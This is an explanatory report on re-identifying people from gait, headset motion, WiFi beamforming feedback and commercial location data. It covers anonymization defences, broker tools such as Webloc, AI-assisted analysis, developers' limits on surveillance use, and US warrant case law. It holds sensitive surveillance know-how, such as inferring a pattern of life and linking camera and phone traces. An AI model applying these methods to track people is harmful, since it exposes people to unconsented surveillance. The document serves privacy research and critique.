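| Virtual reality headset | Yes | They know it tracks them, but may not know who keeps the recording | Stop using the headset or the shared app |
| Force-sensing floor | No | Probably not, if the sensors are under the surface | Take another route |
| Lidar or radar | No | Sometimes, if they recognize the housing, but the beams are invisible | Stay out of range |

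People have the most control over phones and headsets, but even that is limited. Android apps can normally read the accelerometer up to 200 times a second without asking for permission, so a user may not know which apps to remove. Someone whose job requires a headset can't easily refuse to wear it.

WiFi identification is the hardest of these methods to notice. Todt and colleagues point out that people recognize a camera as surveillance and may avoid it, while a router looks like an ordinary convenience. Several earlier papers described WiFi identification as protecting privacy because it takes no pictures. Switching off one's phone doesn't prevent identification, since the feedback can come from laptops, televisions and card readers already connected in the room.

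## Can gait and body signals be anonymized?

Blurring a face in a video stops face recognition but barely affects gait recognition, which works from the body's outline or joint positions. Blurring the whole person hides more, but it also hides what they are doing, which is often why someone wanted the video.

*Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cuts everyone out of a clip and prompts a video-generating model to fill each gap with someone of a different age, build, skin tone and outfit, doing the same thing. The researchers used recognition software to try to match the people in 50 original clips to their replacements at a different moment in the clip. Face recognition succeeded 4.9% of the time and gait recognition 42.6%, compared with about 2% for guessing.

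Gait probably survived because each gap keeps the original person's shape and movement. Each clip had its own camera angle and activity, so the software may have matched some clips by those instead of by the person. But it had never been trained on altered video, and an attacker who trained it on such video might do better than 42.6%.

### Removing one feature at a time

In *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait* (2022), Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues examined which parts of a walk identify someone. They used 20 strides from each of 57 young adults, recorded in a laboratory with 62 reflective markers on each person's body. They removed one feature at a time, retrained a recognizer on what was left and measured its accuracy. They also asked 22 people to rate how natural the altered walks looked, from 1 to 5.

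| What remained of the recording | Right person identified | How natural it looked |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except small variations between moments | No drop | 5, same as the original |
| Everything except the legs | 97% | Less natural |
| Only the legs | 100% | Somewhat natural |
| Only the first pose | 94% | 2 |
| Only the average pose | 91% | 2 |
| Only the head | Under 60% | Not natural |
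| Only the finest digits of each marker's position | About 2%, or chance | Not natural |

The recognizer identified everyone from the legs alone, and was almost as accurate using only the rest of the body. It could also identify most people from a single still pose. Combining changes hid identity better. When the researchers subtracted each marker's main path and averaged what was left into one pose, accuracy fell to 45%. Only one change reduced accuracy to chance by itself, and the result no longer looked like walking.

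The parts of a walk are hard to hide separately because they depend on one another. If a motion-capture marker is missing, software can estimate its position from neighbouring markers. Software can also smooth away random noise, because a real knee can't jump 10 cm sideways between two frames.

The results may understate how much each feature matters. Telling 57 people apart takes only about 5.8 bits of information, and a detailed laboratory recording probably contains far more. Removing the legs could therefore destroy a lot of identifying information and still leave enough for this test. In a gallery of thousands, the same change might protect people much better.

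### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Many published protections look better than they are because researchers test them with a recognizer trained only on unaltered recordings. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that cuts every face image into blocks and always shuffles them the same way. An ordinary face recognizer would fail completely, but anyone who knew the order could put the blocks back.

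In practice, an attacker can often prepare for an anonymization method. If a company builds the method into a product, the attacker can run recordings of known people through the same software and train a recognizer on the results. The recognizer then learns whatever identifying patterns the method leaves behind.

The researchers tried this with several simple gait protections on the same 57 people. Recognizers trained on unaltered walks scored no better than chance against any of the protections, but retrained ones mostly did much better. Against lighter noise, the best training mix was one-quarter altered recordings and three-quarters unaltered. Only the heaviest noise kept a retrained recognizer close to chance, and the study didn't measure whether those recordings were still useful.

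Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) developed *MIRAGE*, a system that takes a stream of joint positions and shifts each frame based on the earlier ones. They tested it on 40 people doing everyday actions, not only walking. A recognizer identified the person in 75.4% of unaltered clips and 10.4% of altered ones. After retraining on altered clips, it identified 43.4%, and the best of the other retrained recognizers reached 49.3%. Guessing would give 2.5%.

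MIRAGE appears to cut identification by 86% without retraining, but the cut falls to 42% with retraining. Results also vary widely between people. The ordinary recognizers almost never identified the typical person, but one of them identified the most exposed person in 43.9% of clips.

### Moving the motion to another body

Motion transfer, or retargeting, applies one person's movements to another person's skeleton. This removes the first person's height and limb lengths, which help identify them, but it can leave their style of movement. In *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024), a basic method moved a woman's gesture onto a man's skeleton, and the result looked like a man imitating her. A version trained to defeat identity recognizers removed more of her style.

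Carr and colleagues compared three transfer methods with MIRAGE and with an earlier method by Moon and colleagues that corrects each frame separately. The last column shows how often software retrained on the altered data still correctly identified the person's activity.

| Protection | Identified by ordinary recognizer | Identified by retrained recognizer | Actions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
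| None | 75.4% | – | 89.1% |
| Frame-by-frame correction | 44.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 10.4% | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| Basic motion transfer (DMR) | 14.2% | 38.1% | 43.1% |
| Transfer trained to hide identity (PMR) | 7.3% | 24.2% | 19.9% |
| Newer transfer method (DisentangledTMR) | 22.1% | 12.2% | 55.4% |

The newer transfer method protected people best, but its 12.2% re-identification rate understates the risk. That figure comes from a retrained recognizer, which performed worse than the ordinary one. An attacker would use the ordinary one and get 22.1%. The method also needs a second person's skeleton and a complete clip, so it can't be used live.

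Animators routinely put an actor's movements on a different character, so they may not mind a change of body. Losing the actor's style matters more if that style was the reason for hiring them. The 2024 study also found that altering each frame separately could produce figures that no longer looked human.

Anonymizing gait causes more problems for clinicians, because the features that identify a patient can be the ones they need to measure. Someone recovering from a stroke may take shorter steps on one side, which is both distinctive and medically important. MIRAGE moved joints by an average of 21 cm, which would probably make measurements of step length or joint angles unreliable, even though software could still recognize most actions.

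Altering silhouettes raises the same difficulty. Some methods use neural networks to change the outline's shape and the timing of the steps, then generate a new, natural-looking walk. The changed outline can hide someone's build, but a physiotherapist could no longer trust the step timing. Hanisch and colleagues describe such methods in their 2022 study but don't test how well they protect people.

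### Masking a headset's movements

A headset has to track its wearer accurately, so anonymization can alter only the copy of the motion data that the headset sends to other players or a game's server. The alteration also has to happen almost instantly, because delays can make people feel sick. An attacker, however, can spend hours analyzing a whole session.

Adding random noise to every frame does little to prevent identification. *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (2024) reports that software still identified every user when the noise had a standard deviation of 2 metres, and over 90% of them at 5 metres. As with repeated location reports, the errors largely cancel out. Averaging someone's head height over the 18,000 frames in ten minutes of play at 30 frames per second reduces independent errors of 2 metres to about 1.5 cm. Sending only one frame per second didn't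 prevent identification either.

MetaGuard, an earlier system, added noise to particular measurements, such as height and arm span. In *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a recognizer that still identified over 90% of 500 users across sessions despite existing protections. It learned its own summary of each second of movement, so it could still use other information when a few chosen measurements were hidden.

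They then trained a neural network to mask the movements, much as a voice changer disguises a speaker but keeps the words. They report that in tests with 1,000 users, the network made sessions at least 20 times harder to link than earlier protections did. In a study with 182 participants, masked movements were also 2.7 times harder to tell from real ones than movements altered by earlier methods.

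In games, anonymized movement has to be accurate as well as natural-looking. In Beat Saber, shifting a hand by a few centimetres could turn a hit into a miss on another player's screen. Nair and colleagues found that their anonymization method had little effect on interactions with virtual objects, but they tested this only in simulations. The method was designed to protect data sent to game servers and other players, so the headset's maker would still have the original movements.

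### Releasing only summaries

A clinic or app could delete the recording and release only a few measures, such as average walking speed. More detailed measures give less protection. Many systems that recognize people from headset movements start by reducing each second of movement to its minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation, so releasing those figures would save an attacker that step.

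Much shorter summaries are safer. If a clinic rounds each patient's average speed to one of 20 levels, that number supplies at most 4.3 bits of identifying information on average, far too little to pick one patient out of thousands. Ten unrelated measures with 20 levels each could supply up to 43 bits, which would be more than enough. Averages over large groups of patients reveal even less than summaries of individual patients.

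If only a few averages are kept and the recording is deleted, a clinician can still see whether patients are walking faster after an operation, but no one can later check whether they also swing one arm less. Such summaries are almost useless for animation and games, which need the movement itself.

### Protecting WiFi signals

Encrypting beamforming feedback would stop a stranger from reading it, but Todt and colleagues point out that someone with the network's credentials might still be able to. In a café that gives every customer the same password, that could be a lot of people. Encryption also wouldn't stop the router's owner, or someone who uses modified equipment to measure the radio signal itself.

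Other researchers have added noise to the known test signals that WiFi devices use to measure the channel, either at the transmitter or with a special reflective surface. They have tested this only on experimental radios, and it slows the connection. It may not protect the measurements that a device sends back to the router, because the device compresses them first, which could remove some of the noise. If the noise gets through, the router may aim its signal badly and lose data.

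In December 2025, Seif, Kludze and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback*, proposed adding differentially private noise to the feedback itself. A device normally rounds each angle in its report to the nearest value on a fixed scale. Under their method, it chooses randomly between the two closest values, reporting the nearer one with probability

*p* = *e*^*ε* / (*e*^*ε* + 1)

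At *ε* = 0.1, that is 52.5%, or almost a coin toss. The device still reports a valid value, so the format of the feedback doesn't change.

The guarantee covers only differences between angles that lie between the same two neighboring values on the scale. With the 6-bit scale used in some of the tests, those values are 5.6 degrees apart, so the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. A second version can report any value on the scale, with distant ones less likely. This extends the guarantee to the full range of angles but makes the feedback less accurate.

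The effect on the connection depends on how much randomness the device adds. In one simulation, the router delivered a median of 89% of the signal power that perfect aim would, compared with 97% for ordinary rounding. In another, the device replaced some angles with random nearby values while an attacker tried to tell whether someone was standing, walking, jogging or running.

| Share of angles randomized | Average signal power, compared with perfect aim | Attacker's error rate |
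|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 19% |
| 30% | Over 75% | Over 50% |
| All | About 54% | About 73% (guessing: 75%) |

A phone near the router might work despite the weaker signal. With every angle randomized, a connection that needed 80% of the ideal power would lose about 70% of its packets, while one that needed 50% would lose fewer than 40%.

These results don't show that the method would stop the BFId attack. Seif and colleagues tested it against an attacker who estimated speed, not identity, using a fixed formula that didn't adapt to the noise. A single walk in the BFId experiment also produced about 29,600 angles. At *ε* = 0.1 per angle, the privacy budgets add up to 2,960, which is too large to limit privacy loss meaningfully. Tighter accounting would lower the total, but not nearly enough. A retrained version of BFId would be a much better test.

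Privacy protections could next come from IEEE 802.11bf, a standard designed to make WiFi sensing work across different manufacturers' devices. In October 2025, Todt and colleagues wrote that the planned standard had no privacy protections, and urged the IEEE to add some or abandon beamforming. It is unconfirmed whether the standard now contains any. Even if it does, devices that send ordinary unencrypted feedback would stay exposed until someone updated or replaced them.

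### What individuals can do

Changing clothes is the defense with the best evidence, at least against cameras. It made silhouette software much less accurate in the MMGait comparison, though most searches still succeeded. Training recognition software on similar outfit changes can remove much of the benefit, as it did for IDWorld.

Walking differently seems to help less. Hanisch and colleagues used software to give all 57 walkers the same step rhythm or the same size of movement, and neither change made them harder to identify. BFId also still worked when people walked fast or carried a load. But no one in these experiments was asked to disguise their walk, and doing so might change more features at once.

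Loose clothes or high heels might work better against WiFi identification, but the BFId experiment didn't test them. Changing shoes can also make a force-sensing floor less accurate at identifying people, though the effect is smaller if its software was trained on varied footwear.

A disguise also has to vary from one outing to the next. If someone wears the same long coat and heavy boots to every protest, the software has consistent recordings to learn from and could link those visits to one another, even if it never matched them to the person's ordinary walk.

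## What movement records reveal and who buys them

Following a phone for months shows much more than who owns it. Police and intelligence analysts use the term "pattern of life" for the routine of places, times and companions they can read from someone's movements. Several companies sell software that can work one out for every phone in a file of location records.

### How software builds a pattern of life

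The software first separates stops from travel, as it does when finding anchors. If it counts only stays of at least 15 minutes within 100 metres, it skips phone 4471's wait at a red light but records its half hour at the dentist's. If the phone reports its location only once an hour, the software may miss the dentist visit.

The software then labels each stop. The hours a person spends there usually show whether it is home or work. For other stops, the software checks a map for what is nearby, which causes many mistakes because a dentist and a betting shop can share an entrance.

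To find routines, the software divides the week into slots and calculates for each place

*P*(place | slot) = (weeks when the phone was there in that slot) ÷ (weeks with any record in that slot)

If 4471 has records for 40 Tuesdays at 10 a.m., and 38 of them are at the school, the result is 95%.

Finding companions takes more care, since hundreds of strangers may catch the same train every morning. One approach scores each place and time two people share, using the same bits that measure how well a point singles someone out, and adds up the scores. A night at a remote cottage where only one phone in a million is present scores about 20 bits, which is more than the total for four mornings at a rush-hour station. Strangers who commute on the same timetable can still build up a misleadingly high total, because they overlap every day.

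Software can use the same probabilities to flag departures from routine. There is a 5% chance that 4471 is somewhere other than the school on a Tuesday morning, and the software can send an alert when that happens. The owner may have a secret appointment, or may just have flu. A large enough file will also contain many rare events. A rule that flagged one phone in 1,000 each day would produce 100,000 daily alerts from 100 million phones.

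### What a model can infer from visits

*Where you go is who you are* (Wiedemann, Kounadi and colleagues, 2023) measured how well software can label places when the positions are imprecise. The study used check-ins by 1,083 people in New York and 2,293 in Tokyo on Foursquare, an app for recording places visited. A model assigned each place one of 12 types, such as dining, nightlife or spiritual centres, based on the coordinates, the times of the visits and a public list of nearby places. The researchers then used the labels to profile each person by the share of their visits to each type.

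Researchers blurred the data by moving each position at random within a chosen radius. With a radius of 200 metres, their model still labelled 49% of the New York places correctly. Using only when and how often people visited, with no location data, it labelled 30% correctly in New York and 39% in Tokyo.

The researchers also checked whether the estimated profiles were distinctive enough for an attacker to pick out each owner's true profile from everyone's. The table shows, for the typical user, how much more likely the attacker was to choose the right person than if they had guessed at random.

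| Radius within which positions were moved | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|
| 100 metres | 11 times |
| 200 metres | 3.7 times |
| 400 metres | 2.1 times |

Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that the risk becomes negligible at around 200 metres, which seems too optimistic because some users are much easier to identify than the typical user. At 100 metres, roughly a fifth of users were at least 250 times more likely to be identified than by guessing. Even at 1.2 km, the right person was among the five closest profiles in more than 10% of attempts, compared with 0.6% by chance.

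The attack was easier because every visit was to a place on a public list, and the list came from Foursquare itself. When the researchers used places from OpenStreetMap instead, the model did much worse. They also left out homes and workplaces, and a visit to a friend's flat would be harder to label than a visit to a bar. The study tested only types of activity, so it doesn't show how often software would be right about age, religion or illness. Someone who regularly goes to a church, for example, may be religious or may just work there.

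### From an app to a customer

If 4471's owner opens a weather app at the bus stop, the phone's location can be sent out through an advertising auction or through another company's code in the app. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), from a research group at the University of Toronto, describes both routes. Auctions send out an average European's data a few hundred times a day. A surveillance company can buy that data from a broker or collect it by joining the auctions itself.

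A typical record contains a device identifier, a time, a position and the name of the app that collected the data. The identifier is usually the phone's advertising ID, which is the same across many apps, so a broker can link a weather app's record of the phone at a bus stop to a game's record of it at home. One broker claimed to collect data from 40 million phones through code in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps. Its data reached the US military through another firm.

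Apple's tracking controls have made location data harder to get, and brokers now concentrate on apps that need a location to work, such as weather and dating apps. Much of the data they sell is inaccurate. Citizen Lab argues that this hardly matters for following a particular person, as long as their phone is in the data. But errors in that person's own records could place them at a crime scene they never visited.

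Journalists have obtained two large files that show what buyers of location data receive. In 2019 the New York Times analysed more than 50 billion positions from over 12 million phones in the United States, about 4,200 per phone, and used the traces to identify people, including a senior defence official. In 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk examined 3.6 billion positions in Germany, linked to up to 11 million advertising IDs. A US broker had supplied the data as a free sample. Even with an average of only about 330 positions per ID, the reporters could follow people to intelligence offices and military bases, and from there to their homes.

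Most police departments have no use for a huge raw file of location records, so other companies sell them tools to search the data. One is Fog Data Science, a US company founded by former Homeland Security officials. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that police had used its product, Fog Reveal, to search hundreds of billions of records from 250 million devices and to map people's routine movements, known as "patterns of life".

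### Webloc

The best-documented tool of this kind is Webloc. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced it in 2020, and the US company Penlink has sold it since the two merged in 2023. Customers buy it as an add-on to Tangles, a system for searching social media and the web.

Citizen Lab worked out what Webloc can do mainly from contract documents, software release notes and a leaked sales proposal to El Salvador's police. According to the proposal, Webloc covered up to 500 million devices worldwide in 2021. It received new records every 4 to 24 hours and, according to a 2023 document, included three years of history.

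A customer can start with a device and see where it has been, or draw a boundary on a map and list every phone inside it. The system can also find phones that were in two areas, such as both ends of a suspected smuggling route. In one screenshot, a search of areas in Italy and Romania returned 1,433 records and highlighted two devices seen in both countries. A heat map separates daytime from nighttime locations, which helps identify the phone owner's home and workplace. Other functions search for people who visit the same places and send an alert when a phone appears somewhere new.

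The 2021 documents also describe a profile for each phone, with age, sex, installed apps and advertising categories. One profile was of a man aged 18 to 24 in Hungary, classed as a regular commuter interested in basketball and luxury goods. The names of WiFi networks a phone had joined could add a surname or an employer to the profile.

The evidence about customers varies in strength, as these examples show.

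| Customer | What is known | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Licences for Webloc and Tangles worth up to $2.3 million, September 2025 to September 2026 | Public contract document |
| Los Angeles police | One-year contract from 2022 | Police records |
| Tucson police | Used it in 2023 | Internal police report |
| Hungarian intelligence | Customer since at least 2022, with six new Webloc licences in March 2026 | Procurement records and anonymous sources |
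| El Salvador's police | Bought it for use in 2021 | Leaked documents and press reports |
| Austrian interior ministry | Customer | Confirmed after the April report |
| German Federal Police | Reported customer | Bloomberg's reporting; the ministry refuses to comment |

Other US customers have included the Navy's intelligence office, the Texas Department of Public Safety, and the district attorneys of Queens and the Bronx. In Europe, Citizen Lab sent 96 freedom of information requests and learned little. Five British police forces said they had no information on Webloc, and 39 would neither confirm nor deny having any.

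In November 2026, Bloomberg named security agencies in eight more countries: the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel (Mackay, 2026, *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System*). Bloomberg had seen training material and spoken to seven current and former employees (Meineck, 2026, *Bundespolizei soll Online-Werbung für Überwachung nutzen*). Penlink had shown in sales presentations how to follow people who visited the European Central Bank or walked near Parliament in London. Bloomberg describes 12 months of history and hourly updates, which is less history but much faster delivery than in the 2023 document.

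Private companies may be the next buyers. *Gefährliches Überwachungs-Werkzeug breitet sich aus* (Meineck, 2026) reported in August that someone had apparently offered Webloc to the luxury goods group LVMH. The offer doesn't show that LVMH bought it.

Penlink disputes much of this. It told Citizen Lab in April that the findings relied on inaccurate information or a misunderstanding and included countries where it does no business, but it didn't name those countries. It also said Webloc contains only locations tied to device identifiers, without age, sex or interests. That may be true of the current version, since the documents describing those profiles date from 2021. But a 2025 Penlink brochure still advertises "demographic insights".

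In a July statement to the Committee to Protect Journalists, Penlink (2026) said that its suppliers obtain users' consent and remove sensitive locations. It says it vets customers outside the United States and forbids them to use its products for human rights abuses. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked whether sensitive locations are removed. Even if they are, the gaps in the data may reveal where someone went. A phone that reaches a hospital bus stop every Thursday at 1:50, disappears from the data, and reappears at the stop at 3:10 has probably been to the hospital.

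### Confirmed harms and warnings

Some people have already suffered consequences from being tracked with commercial location data. In 2021 a Catholic news site, The Pillar, used commercial data from the dating app Grindr to follow a phone that it linked to the general secretary of the US bishops' conference, who then resigned. In 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that an official had used purchased location data to track coworkers, with no investigative purpose.

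Location data has also been used to target people based on their health care. Senator Ron Wyden reported in 2024 that an anti-abortion group had used a broker's location data to send adverts to people who had visited any of about 600 Planned Parenthood locations in 48 states. The campaign didn't need anyone's name, because an advertising ID is enough to deliver an advert. IBTimes UK's *Data Brokers Can Now Track You to an Abortion Clinic* (2026) warns that brokers can also sell guesses about people's health. The warning is plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has lost a job or an insurance policy because of such a guess.

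Tucson's police bought Webloc and Tangles for sex trafficking investigations. According to their own report, they later used the system against burglars and cigarette thieves, and to monitor protests during visits by presidential candidates. Citizen Lab calls this mission creep. The report doesn't show that any protester was harmed.

There is stronger evidence that location data exposes soldiers and spies than that it has led to harm. The 2024 German investigation showed that anyone could have followed phones in and out of military sites, but it didn't show that an enemy had done so. In 2026 a Citizen Lab researcher spoke to the Financial Times about attempts to track US personnel during the Iran war. Citizen Lab notes that those attempts exploited weaknesses in mobile networks, so they aren't evidence about advertising data.

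Targeted adverts can also infect devices with spyware. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* confirmed that this happened at the broadcaster Al Jazeera, without anyone clicking on the adverts. This is a different harm from tracking someone's movements, but it makes a broker's knowledge of which phone belongs to whom more dangerous.

### What investigators say they gain

Penlink says its customers find kidnapped children, fight human and drug trafficking, and identify possible terrorist threats, though its statement includes no individual cases. The Spokesman-Review reports that governments also want purchased data for intelligence on foreign adversaries. These are serious purposes, and speed could matter a great deal in a kidnapping.

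Tucson's report describes how police used Fog Reveal after a series of thefts to search for phones that had been near several of the scenes. The results led them to a bar where the suspect worked, to his former girlfriend, and to an apartment where the phones kept ending up after each crime. In Texas, an analyst looked for phones that had been at both an immigration checkpoint and a shop named on a receipt, and found six. The sheriff didn't say whether they led to an arrest. Fog Reveal also played a part in the investigation of a nurse's murder in Arkansas in 2020.

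These cases show that the method can produce leads, but not how often it does or whether police could have found the same people another way. Use seems to vary widely. Los Angeles police ran 1,319 searches on Cobwebs in 2023, up from 136 the year before, while an analyst in Pinal County, Arizona, had used it only a few times.

Outsiders can't easily check the results, because the tools rarely appear in court files. Texas Observer reporters contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. Either Tangles contributes little to prosecutions, or investigators use it for leads and leave it out of court filings.

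### How AI changes the work

Until recently, an analyst had to know which menus and filters to use. Now a language model can turn a plain request such as "phones that were at both addresses last week" into a database query, and another model can summarize a year of stops in a paragraph. The analyst no longer needs much training and has less reason to limit a search to a few people.

Penlink sells CoAnalyst, an investigation product that uses generative AI. Hungary's March purchase included almost two dozen CoAnalyst licences and a few for a package called "Full AI", which reportedly adds face recognition, language processing and automated insights to Tangles. Public documents don't show whether these products can analyse Webloc's location data directly.

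A fluent summary can also hide doubt. If the records show only that a phone stopped within 50 metres of a building containing a clinic and a gym, the summary should mention both. Mentioning only the clinic presents a guess as a medical fact, and an analyst who reads hundreds of summaries a day is unlikely to check the map.

The bigger change may come from combining different kinds of records. Suppose number-plate readers log a car at three junctions, and about one in 1,000 of a city's million phones is near each junction in the same minute as the car. Keeping only the phones that were near all three would usually rule out every phone outside the car. A passenger's phone would match as well as the driver's, so this method identifies the car's occupants more reliably than its driver.

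Cameras can keep tracking drivers after they get out of their cars. Veritone, a US company, sells software called Track that follows people through recorded video by their body size, hair, clothes and accessories, without using their faces. According to MIT Technology Review, Track had about 400 customers in 2025, including police forces and universities. Flock Safety, which makes number-plate readers, lets police search its images of vehicles by typing a description.

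Errors build up along such a chain. If software is right 95% of the time when it links a person on one camera to the next, and the errors are independent, it will follow the right person through ten links only about 60% of the time. A change of coat could end the chain earlier. But a phone trace can help correct these errors, since a phone that was near all eleven cameras at the right times is strong evidence that the links are correct.

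Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that AI can assemble scattered data into a full picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar case in a court brief in March (ACLU and CDT, 2026). The Swiss experiment on naming phone owners is consistent with their concern, since an attempt cost $2.24. There is still little public evidence that an agency has compiled such pictures for a whole population.

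### What AI developers allow

AI developers can refuse to let customers use their models this way, and one refusal led to a lawsuit. In January 2026, the US Department of Defense asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models. The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* explains that Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

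Anthropic kept both limits. In a February statement, it cited the government's ability to buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant as an example of the problem. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts, and Anthropic sued.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In a separate case in September, a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the designation and upheld it, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

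OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. As first announced, the agreement didn't explicitly prohibit analyzing bought data about Americans, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). In early March, OpenAI said it would add a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The ban might not cover a search of everyone near a building, since such a search collects bystanders' data without deliberately targeting them.

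Both companies' limits protect Americans. Anthropic says it supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so its ban on domestic surveillance wouldn't stop a US agency from using Claude to study the movements of people in Frankfurt. Its general usage policy is broader and forbids tracking people's location without their consent, but Anthropic can agree to different terms with government customers. None of these rules apply to an agency or contractor that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

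## When police need a warrant for movement records

US police can buy location records, demand them from a company, or collect them with their own cameras. Whether they need a warrant depends mainly on whether a court would consider what they did a search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police generally need a judge's warrant for one. The judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence, and the warrant must specify what police may search. If something isn't a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't limit it, and an officer can do it to anyone without suspecting them of a crime.

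Since 1967, US courts have held that the government conducts a search whenever it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. This test is difficult to apply to movement records because a company usually holds them.

### Records that a company holds

In 1976 the Supreme Court decided that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's copies of cheques and deposit slips, because the customer had handed them over voluntarily and taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. Three years later the Court applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers people dial. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave almost every location trace unprotected, because a phone network or an app company nearly always has a copy.

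The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained Timothy Carpenter's cell-site records without a warrant while looking into a series of shop robberies. By five votes to four, the justices ruled that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. They reasoned that the records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people don't really choose to share them, since a phone creates them automatically.

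The government had also argued that the records were too imprecise to matter, because each one showed only that the phone was somewhere in a large sector. The Court replied that police could combine the records with other information, and that obtaining them is still a search even if police have to draw inferences from them. It left open whether police need a warrant for less than seven days of records, or for a "tower dump", which lists every phone that connected to a particular mast at a particular time. It also said it wasn't questioning the use of ordinary security cameras.

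### Dots over Baltimore

In 2020 Baltimore's police tested a system that photographed roughly 90% of the city from the air every second. A contractor's planes flew for up to about 12 hours a day, in daylight. Each person appeared as a dot, with no visible face, clothes or recognizable gait. After a serious crime, analysts could follow the dots from the scene, backwards and forwards in time, to see where people had come from, where they went and whom they met. The contractor kept the images for 45 days.

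A community group called Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle and two local activists sued to stop the flights. A trial judge refused to halt them, and a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, agreed. In June 2021 a narrow majority of the full court reversed that decision in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*.

The city argued that a dot identifies nobody. Analysts lost a dot whenever the person went indoors or night fell, so they could produce only short, nameless tracks. The majority answered that police could work out names from context. A dot that leaves a house in the morning and returns in the evening probably belongs to someone who lives there, and police could compare the dots with ground cameras and number-plate readers. The judges added that people's movements are so distinctive and habitual that a few points are almost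 always enough to identify someone. They saw the 45 days of images as a record of the whole city's movements, much like Carpenter's phone records, and ruled that accessing it was a search.

The judges' claim about a few points goes too far, because it treats singling out a trace as the same thing as naming the person who left it. The dots in the aerial images were also harder to use than phone records, because no identifier linked a person's dots from one day to the next. An analyst had to find each person again every morning, which is easy at a house where one person lives and close to impossible at the door of a large block of flats. The majority's argument was therefore strong for people living alone in houses but weak for people in large blocks, although the planes recorded both groups.

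The dissenting judges would have accepted the trial judge's finding that the system could follow people only briefly and in public, which police have always been free to do. They also stressed how badly Baltimore needed help with its murder rate. The flights had ended before the ruling, but the ruling still binds federal courts in those five states.

### The geofence warrant in Chatrie

*Chatrie v. United States* began after a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Camera footage seemed to show him talking on a phone as he approached. With no suspect, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone recorded in an area around the time of a crime. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

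The warrant had three steps. Google first gave police records without names for 19 users near the credit union, then wider movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three. A judge approved all three steps at the start, but the warrant contained very little guidance on how officers should choose whom to examine more closely. Officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. One of the final three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area straight afterwards.

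The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Fourth Circuit's judges then split seven to seven on whether a search had occurred.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that there had been a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found Google's location records more intrusive than the cell-site records in Carpenter. Google logged a position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in Carpenter, and both kinds of records let police look back at anyone's movements with almost no effort. Users also consulted and edited their Google histories, as they might a diary. Kagan rejected the argument that users had volunteered the data, because Google prompted them repeatedly and warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise.

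The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to reveal much. The majority answered that even one visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private, and that police using a geofence can choose which place and hours to look at. It added that an officer can't know in advance what the data will show, so whether the request is a search can't depend on the result. The majority concluded that the length of a phone location record doesn't affect whether obtaining it is a search.

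Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by another route, treating the location history as Chatrie's own property, which Google merely stored.

Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined in part, would have applied the third-party doctrine. Chatrie had turned on an optional service, and police had asked for two hours of data centred on a public place. Alito also asked why phone locations should have protection that bank records lack, when card payments can reveal the same clinic visits and political causes. The majority's explanation, that people don't really share the data they create by using a phone, could as easily cover search histories or payments made through an app.

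### What the justices left undecided

The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were invalid, because officers chose whom to investigate without going back to a judge. The Fourth Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Chatrie will probably lose anyway because of the good-faith exception, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

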